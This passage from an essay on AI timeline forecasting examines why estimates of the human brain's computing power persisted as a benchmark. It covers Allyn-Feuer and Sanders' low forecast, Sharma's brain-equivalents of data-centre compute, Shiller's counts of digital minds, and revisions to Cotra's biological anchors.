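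### Where the brain figure is still in use

Sceptics have also used the brain as a benchmark. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance at 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities. The smallest, 16%, was the chance that running an AI as capable as a person would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. They took the brain to perform 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's best guess. They thought that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most two orders of magnitude in 15 years, and they allowed for an error of four orders of magnitude either way. Without the 16% factor, their answer would have been 2.5%, so the brain figure lowered the forecast about sixfold.

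Models that run on perhaps a millionth of the 10²⁰ FLOP/s estimated in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" now do work that companies pay for, so the estimate looks far too high as a guide to the cost of such work. But the paper's forecast was about AI that does nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, and its other nine probabilities do not depend on the brain.

The figure is also still used as a unit of measurement. Sharma uses it to express how much machine thinking the world's energy could support, taking 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as one brain within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Data centres drew about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts in 2024. Sharma divides this by 1.3 to account for cooling and other overheads, and assumes that 5 to 30% of the rest went to AI. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, that gives 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s, or the equivalent of 180,000 to 1.1 million brains. Sharma calls this a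 rough yardstick and does not claim that the machines contain that many minds.

The brain figure can mislead even when it is used only as a unit and not to forecast a date. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that earlier attempts to count future digital minds, including Bostrom's and Carlsmith's, started from numbers of basic operations. Shiller mostly counts AI systems by the roles they fill, such as a virtual friend or an office worker, partly because it is unclear what a given number of operations means. Shiller estimates that there will be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s.

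### Why the benchmark outlasted the blueprint

The best explanation for why people kept using the brain as a benchmark is that compute became the main input to AI. Kurzweil and Bostrom had expected progress to depend on neuroscience as well, but it came mostly from larger training runs and better algorithms for using them. Forecasters could update a forecast stated in FLOP with each new result, but had nothing with which to update one stated in discoveries about the cortex. However, this explains only the success of the half of Cotra's model that projects how much compute developers will have, which uses no brain figure. Davidson, Kokotajlo and Cotra herself have all kept that half while setting aside the model's estimate of how much compute is required.

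Using the brain as a benchmark also required less knowledge than copying it. Carlsmith could get a usable number by counting synapses and spikes, and forecasters used it even though his uncertainty spanned a factor of 10,000. Rapid growth has further reduced the effect of such errors. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold error in the brain figure changes the training requirement about 60-fold, which shifts the forecast by about four and a half years at the 2.5-fold annual growth she assumed but by only one to two years at 10.7-fold. Kurzweil's and Bostrom's guesses about neuroscience carried more risk, because a missing principle of the cortex could have delayed a copy of the brain indefinitely. However, because a tenfold error now moves the date so little, the brain figure does little to determine it.

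Forecasters also revised the benchmark whenever it ran into problems. When computers neared the brain's running compute without producing AI, Cotra moved the comparison to training compute. By the time training runs reached the compute of a human lifetime, she had already raised that anchor 10,000-fold. In 2022 she lowered the bar for transformative AI, and in 2025 Crox replaced the requirement altogether. Independent evidence supported the move to training compute, since the scaling laws had shown that training compute predicts a model's performance. There was much less support for raising the lifetime anchor, because one of the two adjustments only removed amounts of compute that developers had already tried without success. Similar revisions could also have saved the blueprint claim, for example by counting every artificial neural network as a copy of the brain.

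The benchmark's reputation is partly due to luck. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Legg's of 2028 are now close to forecasts based on measurements of AI. Kurzweil's argument depended on cheap computers, which arrived late, and brain simulations, which did not arrive, so even if his date proved right, little of that would be due to his argument. Forecasters also tend to choose dates a few decades ahead, so with enough forecasts made around 2000, some were bound to fall in the late 2020s. Legg has a better claim to have been right for the right reasons, because by his later account he relied on trends in computing power and data and needed no estimate of the brain's computing power.
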